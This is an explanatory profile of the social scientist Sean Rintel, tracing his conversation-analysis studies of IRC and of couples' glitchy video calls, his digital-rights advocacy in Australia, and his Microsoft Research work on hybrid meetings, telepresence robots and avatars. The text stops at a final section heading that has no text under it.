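# Sean Rintel: a career from conversation analysis to Microsoft Research

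## How was Sean Rintel trained, and what did he study first?

Sean Rintel is an Australian social scientist who studies how people talk and work together through technology. He works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for that use. He lectured at the University of Queensland in Brisbane and then joined Microsoft Research, where he worked on video calls, meetings and, later, generative AI.

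Rintel came to this work from the study of talk rather than from computing. At the University of Queensland he took a BA with honours and then a master's in English, on computer-mediated communication (conversation that people hold through computers). He received his PhD in sociology, with a specialism in communication, from the University at Albany, State University of New York, in 2010. In his Microsoft profile, he gives his training as ethnomethodology and lists conversation analysis and membership categorisation analysis among his methods. His early studies are hard to understand without some knowledge of these approaches.

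### Ethnomethodology and conversation analysis

Ethnomethodology is the branch of sociology that studies the methods people use to make everyday activities orderly and understandable to one another. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel founded it. At a bus stop, for example, an ethnomethodologist is interested in how people let each other know that there is a queue and where it ends, more than in why they respect queues.

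Conversation analysis is the close study of recorded and transcribed talk, turn by turn, to see how people manage interaction. Analysts want to record interactions that would have happened more or less anyway, and they transcribe them in far more detail than a journalist would. In the transcripts in Rintel's *Tech-tied or tongue-tied?* (2013), a full stop in brackets marks a pause of under half a second, and longer pauses are timed in seconds. A colon marks a stretched sound, and square brackets mark two people speaking at once. The transcripts also include glances and smiles.

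The detail is included because the speakers rely on it. Each turn at talk sets up the next. A question calls for an answer, so people notice when silence follows, and the person who asked will usually do something about it. The next turn also shows how its speaker understood the last one, so the first speaker can accept or correct that understanding.

Repair is what people do in conversation to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Someone who says "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" repairs her own words, while someone who says "huh?" starts a repair and leaves the other person to finish it. Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks, who developed conversation analysis together, argued in 1977 that talk in person favours self-repair. Both people hear the same words at the same moment, and the speaker, who knows what she meant, gets the first chance to fix them. Rintel's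 doctoral research is largely about what happens on video calls, where the two people may not hear the same words.

On his website, Rintel describes his approach as close analysis of how people interact through technology, "rather than how they say they do". One reason for this is that people don't remember details such as a pause of a second and a half. Rintel (2013) also argues, in *Video Calling in Long-Distance Relationships*, that people in a conversation cannot read each other's minds, so they have to make their understandings visible to each other as they go. A recording therefore gives the analyst much the same access to those understandings as the participants had, although a couple also has a shared past that no transcript contains, and this can change how a remark is taken. An interview is a separate conversation with its own purposes, and a person explaining an awkward call to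 a researcher may be justifying as well as remembering.

### Strangers on Internet Relay Chat

Rintel's first published research was on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a system on which people type to each other in shared channels, often under nicknames and as strangers. *Strangers in a Strange Land* (Rintel and Pittam, 1997) used logs of these exchanges as its data. Logs are convenient for an analyst of talk because they are already in writing, but they leave out what people did at the keyboard between lines.

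Rintel and his co-author Jeffrey Pittam concentrated on how people began and ended interactions. Starting one is hard on IRC because a newcomer joins a channel where people are already typing to each other and has to get someone's attention with a line of text. A telephone caller has someone's attention as soon as anyone in the household picks up. Rintel and Pittam treated these attempts to start or end an interaction as places where people developed relationships and conveyed feeling without voices or faces to help them.

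Four years later, Rintel, Mulholland and Pittam (2001) devoted a paper, *First things first*, to openings on IRC. They described IRC as the internet's first widely popular "quasi-synchronous" system, in which replies can come within seconds but each person composes a line in private before sending it whole. Earlier research had consistently found that people formed personal connections on IRC. They argued that the field still lacked a systematic account of how the structure of the exchanges and the technology affect how those relationships start and grow.

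Of the three papers, *Time Will Tell* (Rintel, Pittam and Mulholland, 2003) was the most consequential for Rintel's later work. It is about silence on IRC. When someone types a greeting and gets no reply, the other person may be ignoring it, typing slowly, busy in another window, or disconnected, and the sender can't tell which until a line arrives. The paper points out that IRC's design produces a kind of silence that face-to-face and telephone talk do not have, and that on screen it looks almost identical to a deliberate refusal to answer. People still hold each other to account for these silences. A snub and a network fault call for quite different responses, but the person waiting has to choose a response without knowing which occurred.

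### Albany and Anita Pomerantz

Anita Pomerantz, a major figure in conversation analysis, chaired Rintel's dissertation committee. She is best known for her work on preference, which in this field means a pattern in how people respond, not what they privately want. People tend to agree or accept quickly and plainly, but to disagree or refuse after a delay, with hedges and reasons. A short delay before an answer can therefore be enough to warn the other person that a "no" is coming.

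Rintel's 2013 articles both cite Karen Ruhleder and Brigitte Jordan, who showed in 2001 that lag on a video link disrupts this timing. The lag delays answers, so the person who asked may mistake a willing answer for a reluctant one.

Pomerantz and Rintel also published an article together in 2004 on how physicians report readings such as temperature and blood pressure during a consultation. According to Rintel's summary in *Publications*, the annotated list on his website, the way a physician reports a reading implies how much the patient ought to know and care about it, and the patient's reply either goes along with that or resists it. On this account, paternalism is something doctor and patient work out turn by turn rather than a fixed trait of the doctor. Rintel similarly treated a couple's relationship as something the two people keep producing in their talk, so if the talk is full of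 technical glitches, the glitches become part of what they make the relationship from.

### Six couples and a bad connection

For his dissertation, Rintel used flyers and email to recruit six couples in long-distance relationships in the north-eastern United States. They had been together for at least a year and lived at least three hours' drive apart. He gave them webcams and video-calling software and asked them to talk for at least 20 minutes a week for two months, with no set tasks. With the couples' consent, a system recorded every call remotely and automatically, so they had no recording equipment to operate and no researcher in the room, usually a bedroom.

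Rintel's project began as a study of how novices get used to video calling. He had not planned to study distortion, but it occurred during the calls. Sound came through choppy or not at all, and faces blurred or froze. Each couple made between 5 and 11 calls, and Rintel reports that they spent a median of about 8% of the time coping with distortion. He collected 145 cases. In 57 of them the couple tried to fix the technology, and in 42 they tried to recover the lost words or gesture. In the other 46 they remarked or joked about the trouble without trying to fix anything.

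Repair works differently on a call like this. The speaker hears her whole sentence, and only the listener knows that half of it went missing, so the listener gets the first chance to start a repair instead of the speaker. The repair is usually quick and routine. One partner says they missed a word, the other repeats it, and nobody mentions the technology.

It gets more delicate when the subject is delicate. In one call a man whom Rintel calls Des suggests to his girlfriend, Kay, that a friend might sleep on the couch in their hotel room during a group holiday. For a couple who rarely see each other, this is not a small proposal. Kay stops him with a startled request to say it again. Des starts to repeat himself, then breaks off to ask if the sound had cut out. He needs to know, because if she missed the words he should repeat them, and if she heard them perfectly well he may have an argument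 on his hands. (It had cut out.)

The pattern is the opposite for pictures. The couples mostly let frozen faces and lost gestures pass, and the person watching often didn't know there had been anything to see. When someone did pursue a lost gesture, it was the person who had made it, and the gesture was affectionate. Kay teases Des that their bad connection is the reason not to date people who live far away. She winks to soften it, but the picture freezes on her second wink and Des responds coolly. She asks if he liked it, he asks what she did, and she winks again, then once more, until he laughs.

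Some couples found uses for the faults. In another call, a woman called Eva blows a kiss to her boyfriend Hal, but the recording shows only a flash of her hand. She does it again. Hal's picture has been frozen for about a minute, so she cannot see him, and he announces that he has thrown the kiss in the garbage. Rintel notes that Hal can describe himself doing anything he likes because his image is frozen. Rintel had set out to ask whether distortion blocks intimate talk, and cases like this persuaded him that it can also provide material for it.

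### A short exchange, close up

One stretch of Des and Kay's first call shows what the method can detect. Kay has the film *My Fair Lady* playing when the call begins, and she keeps an eye on it throughout. She asks Des about a different film, which he saw the night before. He recommends it, and then she stops replying. He asks twice what she said and says hello twice. She starts to answer but trails off. He asks whether she wants to see the film, with his mouth wide open and his eyebrows raised, but she isn't looking. He waits three seconds and calls her by a pet name. Then he asks, "Can you hear me?" and Kay replies, "Yeah what did you say?"

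Des's question tests the line, and the first word of Kay's answer shows that the sound is working. She then asks him to repeat something that, by her own account, she could have heard. So Des now has good grounds for knowing that the trouble was her attention.

A little later Des asks Kay outright if she is watching her movie. She smiles and says no, in what Rintel labels the tone of someone caught lying. Oddly, Des then asks if she is having trouble hearing him again, although she has just shown several times that she is not. Rintel reads this as offering her an excuse. The sound had been bad earlier in the call, so she could believably have blamed it and spared them both a quarrel about her ignoring him. Kay declines the excuse. Des says that she looks confused, she smiles and says no again, he rolls his eyes, and they move on.

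If a researcher had interviewed Kay and Des a week later, either might have said that the connection was poor or that Kay was distracted, and both would have been true. Neither would probably have reported that Des had checked for a technical fault, found none, and proposed one anyway. People do this sort of thing in a few seconds without putting it into words, even to themselves.

This reading is debatable. Des is smiling and holding his microphone when he asks about her hearing, which fits teasing about as well as it fits offering a tactful way out. The transcript shows much more clearly that a fault was proposed after the test, despite its result, than why he asked.

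Blaming the connection can also fail. In another couple's last call, Kim mentions a long conversation that she and Cam once had about a band, and Cam asks, "Who?" He may have meant the band, but Kim thinks he is asking who had the conversation and accuses him of forgetting it. Cam says that her audio is breaking up and he can't hear her. Only Cam could know whether this was true. Kim still keeps repeating the accusation until he tells her to shush.

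Rintel generalises from these two cases using the sociologist Ian Hutchby's idea of "technologised interaction", in which a device's properties frame what people do with it but do not determine it. Researchers who used this idea had mostly looked at designed features, such as the narrow view of a webcam, and had left glitches to the engineers. Rintel argues that this research should include glitches too, because people have to deal with them in the conversation. He adds that once both partners know the sound could have failed, either can appeal to a fault even if none occurred.

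Rintel (2015) reworked the argument using membership categorisation analysis, the study of how people use categories such as "partner" or "colleague" to make sense of what they and others do. In this chapter he calls both the relationship and the technology "omnirelevant" for the couples, meaning that they can use either one to explain what just went wrong, whatever they are discussing. They can attribute the same silence to an inattentive partner or to a caller with a bad line. In the same year he turned the project into a teaching case for the publisher Sage. He describes it as a guide to gathering, transcribing and analysing such calls, for readers who want to see how choices of method affect the argument they can make.

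### How far six couples can go

Those choices limit how widely the findings apply. The six couples were volunteers under 21, college-educated, native speakers of English and mostly white. Rintel grants that new couples, couples married for several decades and couples who interact only online would probably handle distortion differently. Each of the two 2013 articles also relies on only two of the six couples, and for one article he picked the two who had encountered the widest variety of faults. That selection is sensible for studying what people can do when a glitch occurs, but it is a poor guide to what they usually do.

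His defence, standard in this tradition, is that a few "telling" cases can show how a practice works, and that counting is a separate task. This seems right for the claim that couples sometimes use a fault for their own purposes, since one clear instance establishes that it happens. But a couple, or a company selling video software, would probably also want to know whether glitches wear relationships down on balance, and whether couples who joke about a frozen screen last longer than those who hang up. Answering either question would take many more couples and some measure of how they fared afterwards.

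The recordings also have gaps. The recording system joined each call as a third party, so it could not measure the delay at either end, and it missed anything the couples said about the trouble by phone or text message. The recordings are older than the articles, too. Rintel was already writing about the recording set-up and its data in 2007, and by 2013, when he was a lecturer in Brisbane, the company that supplied the software no longer existed. The 8% figure describes home internet connections when the recordings were made.

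## What did he do at the University of Queensland before joining Microsoft?

Rintel began teaching in the United States, where he did his doctorate, and then returned to the University of Queensland. He taught communication, media and cultural studies in its School of English, Media Studies and Art History for about two years. UX Magazine's author profile, *Sean Rintel*, gives his title as associate lecturer in communication. He then moved to the School of Journalism and Communication as a lecturer in strategic communication, which is about how organisations plan what they tell the public. The university announced the appointment in *Scholar 3.0 joins our School*, a notice dated 14 February 2012. He told the school that he wanted to include communication technology in every course he taught and ground it in classic communication theory, so that his students could adapt when the tools changed.

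He stayed until 2014. He kept publishing on couples' video calls. He also worked with speech therapists, computing researchers and designers, and wrote about internet culture for general readers.

### Speech therapy and kitchen sounds

In 2012 Rintel's newest interest was telerehabilitation, which is therapy given at a distance, often by video. He was working with the university's Telerehabilitation Research Unit on video chat in speech therapy. Anne Hill's doctoral research at the university had already found that clinicians could assess speech and language disorders validly and reliably over the internet (University of Queensland, 2009).

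Such a project would have good reason to want someone who had studied distorted calls, because a speech therapist listens for faults in how a client speaks, and a poor connection adds others. Rintel's publications list for 2012 to 2016 has no paper on the project, so it's hard to say what came of it.

More survives of his work with Hanif Baharin and Stephen Viller on older people who live alone. They used "soundwalks", in which people pay deliberate attention to the everyday sounds of their homes. In his summary of their 2013 paper, Rintel compares this to a breaching experiment, Garfinkel's technique of disturbing a routine so that people have to notice and explain it. The participants explained sounds by placing people in small stories. (A clatter through the wall might be the neighbour starting dinner.)

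The three researchers applied this in SonicAIR, a system that turned activity in one person's kitchen into live sound in the home of a friend or relative. In two pilot trials, users could follow the other household's rhythms and found them companionable. Two trials are enough to show that people can make sense of such sounds, but not that the sounds reduce loneliness.

### Maps of long texts

A conversation analyst can spend hours on a minute of talk, so the method is too slow for thousands of pages. In *Making sense of big text* (2012), Daniel Angus, Rintel and Janet Wiles proposed a "visual-first" approach to large bodies of text, using the programs Leximancer and Discursis.

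Leximancer finds words that tend to occur near each other, groups them into concepts and draws a map of how the concepts relate. Discursis lays out the turns of a conversation in order along a diagonal and marks the pairs of turns that share concepts. An analyst can then see where one speaker takes up the other's topic and where someone keeps returning to their own, and decide which passages to read closely.

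Discursis is closer to Rintel's training because it treats talk as a series of turns. But it would not have captured most of what he found in Des and Kay's call, where much depended on a three-second wait and a smile.

Rintel and Angus also worked with Richard Fitzgerald to study an interview with the Labour leader Ed Miliband. During the British public sector protests of 2011, Miliband gave largely the same answer to six questions in a pool interview, which one crew records for several broadcasters to share. Each broadcaster would normally have shown a short clip, and repeating the answer made sure the clip contained it. Then the unedited video spread online as the "Miliband Loop", and it looked absurd as a conversation.

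In their 2016 article, the three researchers describe this as separating the interview as people experienced it from the interview as raw material for the news. They conclude that the internet is dangerous for politicians who rely on the old rules. That seems a little strong, since they also say the controversy did not directly affect Miliband's position as leader.

### Why did Twitter have a whale?

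Rintel had studied how couples cope when a call fails. In November 2011, he published an article for designers, *The Evolution of Fail Pets*, about what companies show people when a website fails. He argued that an error message is also a brand message, because failure provokes feelings and people attach them to the product.

A "fail pet" is a mascot on an error page. The best known is Twitter's Fail Whale, which shows a flock of small birds lifting a cartoon whale out of the water. Twitter was often overloaded in 2008, so its users saw the whale frequently. They named it that May and later put it in cartoons, art installations and tattoos. Rintel said that getting people to love an error message was quite an achievement.

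A famous fail pet reminds everyone how often the service fails. Alex Faaborg, a designer at Mozilla, made this point when developers were debating whether to put the Firefox mascot on the browser's crash screen. He feared that people would stop saying they were sick of Firefox crashing and start saying they were sick of the mascot. By the time Rintel wrote, Tumblr seemed to have replaced its monsters with a plain page, and Google and Apple were using simple faces or broken robots that were unlikely to become famous.

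Rintel gave arguments for and against fail pets. People often don't read error messages, so a picture alerts them to a problem faster, but it can also seem flippant to someone who has just lost their work. He found no strong evidence that fail pets were working for users. The retreat he described may be real, but his own evidence was a series of well-chosen examples, which don't show that the mascots did any harm. He advised researching how people will react to a particular failure before deciding on a charming response.

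### Crisis memes

On 9 August 2011, during the riots in England, the *Daily Mail*'s website published a picture of a hooded man holding up a looted bag of basmati rice. By the next day, people on Facebook and Reddit were sharing it with a caption saying that he doesn't always loot, but when he does, it's because he needs some basmati rice. On 15 August, Rintel discussed jokes like this in The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public. He then developed the article into an academic paper.

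Rintel (2013), in *Crisis memes*, argued that people can make such things so quickly because they rarely start from scratch. The caption reworks a beer advertisement in which a suave man says that he doesn't always drink beer, but when he does, he drinks Dos Equis. Internet users had already turned this into a template, with a figure in the middle, a set-up above and a punchline below, so someone who wanted to comment on the riots only had to fill it in.

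Rintel calls this property "templatability". People can keep the structure of a joke and change its content. He traces the habit to web forums of the early 2000s, where typing a short command produced a ready-made picture. An important change came in 2005 with a captioned photograph known as Happy Cat, when people reposted it and also made new pictures on the same pattern. Later, websites such as Meme Generator supplied the artwork and the lettering too.

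Different templates suit different crises. The beer template mocks people who look powerful or want to. Disaster Girl, a child cut out of one photograph and pasted into another, needs no caption, so it is among the first templates used in any catastrophe. During the riots, people pasted her in front of burning shops in Croydon. Another template, "Y U No", shows a sweating cartoon face with its arms held out in exasperation. When floods and cyclones hit Queensland in 2011, someone replaced the face with a map of the state. Readers who know the earlier versions see both a comment on the present crisis and a reminder of earlier ones.

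Rintel expected critics to complain that crisis memes are ghoulish, frivolous and far from the reasoned public debate that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas held up as an ideal. He replied that reasoned debate is only one way people take part in public life. He valued crisis memes less for their content than for letting people take a public position without going through a newspaper or broadcaster.

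One of his examples also shows that memes can make a serious point. The singer Amy Winehouse died around the time of the 2011 mass killings in Norway, and someone used a meme on Reddit to rebuke its audience for grieving more over her than over the victims.

He was less convincing on the complaint that memes favour affluent Western insiders. He answered that the same could be said of almost any practice that depends on communication technology, which is true but doesn't make the problem smaller. He also reported finding no left-wing American examples about news crises in Advice Animals, a large family of memes, although right-wing ones were common. He had not sampled systematically, so this may reflect where he looked. If the pattern is real, a meme template may mostly serve one political side even though anyone can use it.

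Copyright affects free expression because memes often use other people's pictures, and a law that makes it easy to remove a picture also makes it easy to remove what people wanted to say with it. Rintel thought that such use should count as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. He worried about SOPA and PIPA, two bills before the US Congress in early 2012. They would have cut websites accused of infringement off from the domain name system, which browsers use to find sites. Sites would also have had to check every post for infringement, which he argued they could not afford to do.

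Congress shelved both bills, but Rintel expected the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed trade agreement, to bring similar rules to Australia. He gave no example of a copyright owner suppressing a crisis meme, so his argument is a warning about what such laws could do. He wanted internet users to lobby for positive rights to use and share material.

### Electronic Frontiers Australia

By 2013 Rintel was doing some of this lobbying himself as a board member of Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), a non-profit group founded in 1994 to protect the civil liberties of people who use computer networks. EFA's members elect its unpaid board.

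He most likely became chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA) between November 2013 and early January 2014. He signed his articles as a board member in August 2013. Under EFA's rules, the board chooses its chair at its first meeting after the annual general meeting, and the 2013 annual general meeting was on 16 November. A press release, *EFA awards Senator for achievements in digital rights*, names him as chair on 10 January 2014, and EFA's list of media appearances still lists him as chair on 27 February.

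The end of his term is harder to date. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA 2014 Annual General Meeting* (2014) records a board election on 23 November, and he was not among the candidates. David Cake, who had been vice-chair in January, moved the annual report at that meeting. This suggests, but doesn't confirm, that Rintel had left the chair by then or was about to.

As chair, he spoke on television about online privacy and on the radio about the government's plans to deal with cyber-bullying. In February 2014, EFA also called for Australia to adopt fair use, which is close to what he had asked for in the paper on memes.

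His journalism overlapped with this work. He wrote for The Conversation from 2011 to 2014 on subjects including the Facebook Like button and why people were not using Google+, Google's social network. By 2013 he was also writing about surveillance.

### Three digital rights

In mid-2013, former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked details of XKeyscore, a National Security Agency program that let analysts search vast databases of people's internet activity without prior authorisation. Rintel called for three new digital rights in a response published by Electronic Frontiers Australia.

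He argued that people should have control over their personal data, by which he meant knowing what agencies have collected, when, how much, and who can see it. He also called for transparent oversight of the security agencies, with laws that require strict evidence for each search, keep searches narrow and let citizens find out about the proceedings. He thought the people affected should be able to take legal action when an agency searches too widely or loses data.

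Rintel accepted that nobody could undo the technology and that "there may be valid uses" of it, and he did not ask governments to dismantle the systems. He argued that the new rights would be worth having whether or not people trust the government or think it reasonable to trade some privacy for security.

This makes his position easier to accept, but the first right still has a problem. If the police have to tell a suspect what they are collecting, the suspect will probably stop producing it. A rule allowing the police to delay telling the suspect might solve this, but he did not propose one. Australians also had little influence over an American agency. Rintel pointed out that some Australian traffic relied on US services and so came under US law, and he urged Australians to join an American campaign for a digital bill of rights.

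### The 2013 election

Australia held a federal election that September. During the campaign Rintel complained in The Conversation that the mainstream media were barely treating digital rights as an election issue. He had three omissions in mind:

- Australia's part in mass surveillance, including proposals to make companies keep records of their customers' communications.
- A plan to make organisations tell people about data breaches, which had come close to passing on Parliament's last sitting day.
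- The use of section 313 of the Telecommunications Act to block hundreds of thousands of websites without oversight.

He partly blamed the candidates, who had made few announcements on these subjects. Digital rights were also hard to report, since they lacked the drama and comedy of the campaign's gaffes and did not involve much spending. But he thought journalists were mostly at fault, because they covered each day's speeches and forgot what they had learned the day before. Snowden's leaks had dominated the news almost until the campaign began, yet few reporters asked the candidates about them.

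Rintel called his search of the coverage "admittedly non-exhaustive" and acknowledged that he enjoyed stories about gaffes and sometimes wrote them. He was also on the board of a group that campaigned on these issues, as the article stated. A count of election stories by subject would have strengthened his complaint, although he named exceptions, including Greens senator Scott Ludlam's consistent work against surveillance.

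### The case for the powers

Much of the Australian argument was about metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where, rather than what they said. Ludlam, who received a lifetime achievement award from EFA in January 2014, said that agencies had obtained such information without a warrant 293,501 times in 2011–12. He wanted agencies to need a warrant for it, as they do to enter a home.

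The Australian Federal Police, by contrast, wanted more access to metadata to catch criminals, ABC News reported on 27 February 2014, the day of Rintel's radio interview about cyber-bullying. Supporters of such access usually argue that investigators need the records early to work out whom to suspect, when they rarely have enough evidence for a warrant. They also argue that a list of calls reveals less than a recording of them.

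This is a reasonable case for quick access in a particular investigation, but a weaker one for keeping everyone's records in advance, which the government proposed next. EFA campaigned against the plan through the second half of 2014, but Parliament passed it in March 2015, after Rintel had left the university for Microsoft.

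## What has he found about video calls and hybrid meetings at Microsoft Research?

Rintel joined Microsoft Research's lab in Cambridge, England, most likely in 2014. His author profile at The Conversation gives that year and lists him as a postdoctoral researcher. The company's New England lab had already invited him in 2009 to give a talk called "The trouble with video communication".

In Cambridge he first worked with the sociologist Richard Harper and the HCI researcher Kenton O'Hara. Microsoft's list of his publications includes a series of papers he wrote with them between 2015 and 2019, several also with the ethnomethodologist Rod Watson. One was for a workshop on everyday telepresence, technology that lets someone seem present in a distant place. Another is a chapter in *Skyping the Family*, a book about video calls in domestic life. So at first he stayed close to the subject of his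 doctorate, and he later moved towards office meetings, partly through a company contest.

### A phone in the meeting

Video meeting software used to assume that each person had one device. If someone joined a meeting a second time from her phone, to show remote colleagues a whiteboard with its camera, the two devices interfered with each other. Researchers had known about such conflicts since the 1990s.

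Rintel, O'Hara and others at the lab worked on this in Microsoft's 2015 Hackathon, an annual contest in which employees work on ideas outside their normal jobs. Their entry, "Skype Unleashed", was a video of how phones and computers might work together, made to catch the attention of the people who ran Skype. It won the Business category. The prize was a meeting with Kevin Turner, then the chief operating officer, so they had to build a working prototype. According to Microsoft, they jokingly named it Skype Skwid because it had so many tentacles. It later became Project Wellington, after the city whose museum holds the largest known colossal squid.

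The meeting took place in November 2015 and led the group to Brian MacDonald, whose incubation project became Microsoft Teams. The researchers worked with his engineers for the next two years, and Microsoft released the features during 2018. People in a Teams meeting could add a phone as a companion to their computer and use it to show live video, share the phone's screen or control their slides. They could also switch microphones and cameras between the devices without hanging up. These features are now called Companion Mode. Skype also got a version, called TwinCam.

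Few HCI researchers get an idea into a product on this scale. But the release came before the main test of whether combining devices improves meetings, which the team was still looking forward to in 2018. The only feedback in the account is a happy comment from someone in Microsoft's UK marketing department.

### Three awkward moments

Companion Mode was partly meant for hybrid meetings, in which some people share a room and others join remotely. *What was Hybrid?* (2021), a review that Rintel co-wrote, found that most studies of these meetings before the pandemic took place in laboratories rather than ordinary workplaces.

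In *(Re)Configuring Hybrid Meetings* (2020), Saatçi, Akyüz and two colleagues, including Rintel, used conversation analysis to study three episodes from a real hybrid meeting. The 90-minute meeting was recorded in 2018 at a global software company in the UK, with 11 people in the room and two on a wall screen.

In the first episode, a man in the room is giving his update. He says he will steal some of a remote colleague's thunder and looks at the screen for a reaction. The colleague's camera is off and he says nothing. The manager asks where his camera is, calls him "young man", and says someone of his generation should be good at video. She is telling the room that he isn't responding when his picture appears. Everyone cheers, and he says, "Finally." The first man then carries on with his update without asking the colleague anything. Getting the colleague back had taken up the time in which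 he might have spoken.

Nothing breaks in the second episode. As the manager goes round the table, she notices that the screen hangs between two of the people seated there, so she calls on the remote colleagues next instead of leaving them until last. This is considerate, but they can't see the seating order and don't know that their turn is coming. The first one begins by apologising for not being there.

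The colleague from the first episode then gives his update. A loud noise comes out of the speaker, and someone asks if it is a boat. His voice cuts in and out while his lips keep moving. The manager waves at the screen until someone tells her to wave at the camera. She asks him to turn off his video, though she had teased him earlier for having it off. After about a minute and a half she says they "got the gist", and the meeting moves on. Nobody suggests that he phone in or type his update in the chat.

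Des and Kay had the same problem on their video call, since a silence could mean a bad line or a lack of attention. Saatçi and colleagues found that the people in the room responded to trouble much as Rintel's couples had, by fixing it, letting it pass, or working it into the conversation. But while a couple will put up with a lot of repetition for the sake of the relationship, a manager with a dozen people waiting has to keep the meeting going, and can do that by leaving somebody out.

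From this they argued for "meeting-centred" design. Designers had mostly tried to give each remote person better pictures and sound. Saatçi and colleagues wanted software that organisers could set up for a particular kind of meeting, with a speaking order everyone could see and an agreed plan for when a connection failed. It would also show when someone was having network problems, so that others didn't mistake a technical fault for rudeness. The paper won the 2021 David B. Martin Award from EUSSET, a European society for research on technology in its social setting.

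A better connection would have prevented the first and third episodes, but it would not have told the remote colleagues when to speak. An earlier study by Saatçi, Rintel, O'Hara and others also suggests that organisation matters. In that study, meetings of over 100 remote people ran smoothly on sound alone because the participants had organised them so that many could take part while each spoke little. The evidence for exclusion is limited to three moments from one meeting, picked because the two sides were interacting most, so it can show how exclusion happens but not how often. It also comes from a time when most office workers had far less practice at video meetings than they have now.

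### Working from home in 2020

Two years after that recording, the pandemic moved most office meetings onto video. Rintel did much of his research on this change with Abigail Sellen, who had overseen the Companion Mode project. Sellen is one of the best-known researchers in HCI, a Fellow of the Royal Society who has served as deputy director of the Cambridge lab. She and Harper wrote *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2002), about why people kept using paper after computers were supposed to replace it.

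In October 2020, Sellen and Rintel wrote a first report on pandemic work with Priscilla Wong and Advait Sarkar. They then wrote two longer papers with a larger group, using diaries that employees kept while working from home that year.

*The Promise and Peril of Parallel Chat* (2021) is about the typed messages people send during video meetings. Employees liked being able to share a link or make a point without interrupting, but they said side conversations split their attention and made it harder to present.

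*Meeting (the) Pandemic* (2022) argues, in Rintel's summary, that people at work are always balancing getting things done against getting along, and that no design can remove this tension. The group argued that video meetings were tiring partly because companies and their software took the balance for granted and used the same kind of meeting for every purpose. They wanted teams to experiment with the balance themselves.

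A related prototype tried to restore the chat that people have on their way in and out of in-person meetings, which is lost when a video meeting starts and stops at a click. It opened a social space five minutes before each meeting and kept it open for five minutes afterwards. People appeared as bubbles of video and could move between groups. Early testers enjoyed it, but it is unclear whether they would still arrive five minutes early after a month.

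Rintel prefers recordings of what people do to their accounts of it, so the diaries were a departure for him. They were a practical choice when everyone was at home, and they can capture feelings such as tiredness that a transcript would miss. But they were written in an unusual year, when people lost their offices, and often their childcare, while also having many more video calls, so it's hard to separate these causes of fatigue.

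Another 2021 study used telemetry, the records that software automatically keeps about its use. At a global technology company, people sent email during about 30% of the meetings they attended. They did so more often in long, large, recurring or morning meetings. Some were catching up on other work, some found the meeting irrelevant, and some said that multitasking helped them.

The figure does not measure boredom, since an email sent during a meeting may be about the meeting, and someone who reads the news for an hour sends no email. The pattern is more useful than the total because it suggests that the way people set up a meeting affects how much attention it gets, and an organiser can make a meeting shorter or invite fewer people.

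### Robots in the office

A telepresence robot is roughly a video screen on wheels that a remote person drives around a building. It gives that person a physical presence in the office, so it might seem to solve the problem of everyone forgetting the remote colleague on the wall screen.

From 2020 to 2023 Rintel published five papers on telepresence robots with Joel Fischer, Stuart Reeves and Andriana Boudouraki, who was first author of all five. They are part of a programme of ten papers, whose main conclusion is that workplaces fail to adopt the robots when what they can do doesn't match how people behave at work. Someone using a robot still has to join a conversation or enter an office in ways that the people there find normal.

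In a separate project called VROOM, Rintel and others tried to make the robot more like a person. People near it wore augmented reality headsets, which add computer images to the wearer's view, and saw a life-sized avatar in the robot's place. In a study with ten pairs of people, the avatar made it easier to tell where the remote person was pointing and looking. But it seemed to reduce the sense that the remote person belonged there, and the study was too small to explain why.

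Robots are also expensive, and many offices don't have one. In 2024 Boudouraki, Rintel and others described how they designed and evaluated three versions of TableBot, a small robot that sits on the meeting table. They focused on how people negotiate who controls it. For example, a remote person may want to look at the whiteboard just as someone beside the robot wants to turn it towards the speaker.

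### How does Hybridge work?

Hybridge, a prototype that Rintel and 11 co-authors presented in 2024, gives the people in the room and the people outside it different interfaces.

Each remote person has a separate screen at the meeting room table, so her colleagues can turn towards her as they would towards anyone else. On her own computer, she sees a digital twin, a computer model of the meeting room with live video built into it, instead of the usual grid of faces. She can choose which seat to appear in and where to view the room from.

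The researchers tested Hybridge on groups with two people in the room and two remote. Each group did survival tasks, a standard exercise in which people have to agree on what would help them most in an emergency. They did the first task in person, then one with Hybridge and one with an ordinary grid. The researchers varied the order of the last two.

With the ordinary grid, remote people felt less agency and less togetherness than the people in the room. With Hybridge, the gap in agency was no longer statistically significant and the gap in togetherness narrowed. Remote people also felt more physically present with Hybridge, and conversation flowed better, which suggests that the gaps didn't shrink only because the experience got worse for people in the room. The two systems did not differ in how easily people kept track of what was going on.

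This is encouraging, though a gap that isn't statistically significant may still exist. The tasks were also short and friendly, and participants in a survival exercise aren't trying to impress a manager. Hybridge's benefits would have to justify the cost of several extra screens in every room.

Hybridge also reflects a change of emphasis. In 2020 Saatçi and colleagues thought that meetings might have to give up some advantages of sharing a room so that everyone could use the same medium. Four years later, Rintel and the Hybridge team argued that designers should accept the asymmetry and give both the people in the room and the remote participants what they need. The two ideas are compatible, since a shared online whiteboard may suit a brainstorm while Hybridge suits a discussion. But a company equipping its meeting rooms would have to decide which to pay for first.

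### Do avatars have to look real?

An avatar lets someone take part in a video meeting without showing their face. In an experiment published in 2025, Rintel and others compared three kinds of avatar, all in the same cartoonish style: a still picture, a figure that moved in response to the person's voice, and a figure that copied the person's movements through a webcam. Sixty-eight employees of a global technology company, in 16 groups, made decisions together using each kind.

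People found the webcam version more comfortable and inclusive than the other two. They also rated their meetings as more effective with it than with the still picture. They commented that they liked seeing nods and other natural movements, and the researchers concluded that meaningful movement matters more than realism.

The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Every avatar had the same style, so the experiment did not test whether a more realistic face would have helped. None of the three conditions used video either, although the researchers called these avatars a plausible alternative to it.

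Another study from 2025 did compare realistic faces with cartoon ones. Six groups of co-workers, 14 people in all, held regular meetings for about two weeks in Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headsets. Half of the groups began with realistic faces and half with cartoon ones, and they switched halfway through. Those who began with realistic faces made more mistakes about their colleagues' moods, and may have expected more from the faces. Those who began with cartoons said that appearance mattered less as time went on. Whichever faces they began with, people relied most on words, tone of voice and movement. The study gives a reason to doubt that realistic faces are worth the trouble, but 14 people are far too few to settle the question.

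### The people who preferred the grid

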